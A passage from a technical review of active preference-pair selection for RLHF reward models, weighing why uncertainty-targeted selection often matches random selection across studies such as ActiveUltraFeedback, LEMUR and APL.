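*LEMUR* reports a more consistent gain from choosing uncertain pairs. With 300 queries to each simulated teacher, the gain lasted throughout training, but it was so small that the researchers kept random selection as their default. Clip length made a clearer difference. Policies trained on comparisons of single steps soon stopped improving, while those trained on 50-step clips kept improving.

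### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The best-supported explanation is that the pairs that are good for teaching a reward model are not always good for training a policy, because *ActiveUltraFeedback* measured both. This explanation also fits several of the positive results. Zhao and Jun judged their greedy rule by how well the learned reward predicted choices and picked the best of several answers, and neither test trains a policy on the labelled pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues also used the learned reward to pick the best of many answers. That requires telling top answers apart, which is what people do when double Thompson sampling selects the pairs.

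Targeting saves little when informative pairs are common. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are informative enough for random pairs to work well. *LEMUR* also fits this explanation, because its agent begins by exploring as many different situations as it can, so random pairs show varied behaviour.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) found something similar for an assistant that asks new users about their preferences. Random questions scored only 0.01 points lower than the best adaptive rule, on a scale from 1 to 5, in each of four subject areas. The assistant used each answer to infer preferences the user hadn't mentioned, and the paper concludes that this inference mattered far more than the choice of question.

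A rich pool can't explain why random pairs did so much worse than DRTS in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, since both rules chose from the same answers.

Random and targeted selection will also perform equally if the pool contains almost no pairs that separate the intended reward from a proxy. In the summary task, APL ranked 2,048 pairs per round. If a proxy fails on one pair in 10,000, a batch of that size has less than a one in five chance of containing even one separating pair.

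Enlarging the pool would help distinguish this explanation from the previous one. If most pairs are useful, a larger pool should make little difference, but if useful pairs are rare, it should increase the advantage of targeting. In the test with human labels, selection by disagreement went from 2.5 points behind random selection to level with it as the pool grew from 100 pairs to 600. This suggests that useful pairs are rare, but the evidence is limited.

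Random selection may seem to do as well because average accuracy barely reflects rare failures. Ruling out a proxy that fails on 1% of a test set raises accuracy by only about one percentage point, which would fall within the noise threshold for RewardBench 2 and below the variation between runs in most of Oh and colleagues' comparisons. These experiments could have missed a real benefit, but that isn't evidence that there was one. When Chen and colleagues counted how many runs learned a built-in proxy, information gain alone did no better than random selection.

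**Poor uncertainty estimates.** Gleave and Irving found that a committee's disagreement predicted its errors poorly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several ways of identifying a reward model's reliable predictions. Ensembles and dropout generally did better than using no uncertainty estimate, but their performance varied between datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) argues that confidence bounds should be calibrated against the true probability of each choice. Calibration is hard to check when a dataset has only one label per pair.

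InfoMax's formula can also overstate the committee's uncertainty. Suppose one committee member gives two answers 1 and 0 points and another gives them 3 and 2. Both members predict the same gap, so they agree about which answer people will choose and how often. But InfoMax calculates an interval for each answer separately and then combines them. Each answer's reward has a standard deviation of 1 point, so with intervals of one standard deviation the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the chance of choosing the first answer anywhere from 27% to 95%. InfoMax would treat this pair as very uncertain, although variance and mutual information would both be zero. The researchers reduce the problem with a small penalty that keeps the members' scores centred on zero, but InfoMax's poor results are still partly evidence about its formula, and not only about disagreement.

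**Different rules and baselines.** Methods with the same name can select opposite kinds of pairs. Xu and colleagues' "preference certainty" baseline, which they credit to Muldrew and colleagues, selects pairs with the smallest reward gaps, while the original method selects those with the largest. The meaning of "random" also differs between papers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, it means two answers drawn from a pool written by 30 very different models, while for Oh and colleagues it means two answers from the current policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* measured its tenfold saving against offline training.

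Muldrew and colleagues found a benefit from APL, but Oh and colleagues didn't. Both gave random selection the same training procedure as APL, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the difference. Muldrew and colleagues used weaker models and at most 768 labels, and on reviews the gap rule's advantage shrank from 6 points to 2 as labels accumulated. Oh and colleagues evaluated policies after 625 training steps on prompts from a set of 10,000 examples, by which time an early advantage could have disappeared.

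**Simulated labellers.** A simulated labeller can make an active rule look better than it would with people, because it never gets tired or finds a pair confusing. It can also have proxies of its own, as Beaver did when it preferred empty answers. But nearly all of the positive and negative results come from simulated labellers, so simulation alone can't explain why the results conflict. The maze test is the only one here that used real human labels for both random selection and disagreement. It had six participants and 15 labels per reward model, and its pools were much smaller than the one in the simulated test, so we can't tell which of these differences removed the advantage.
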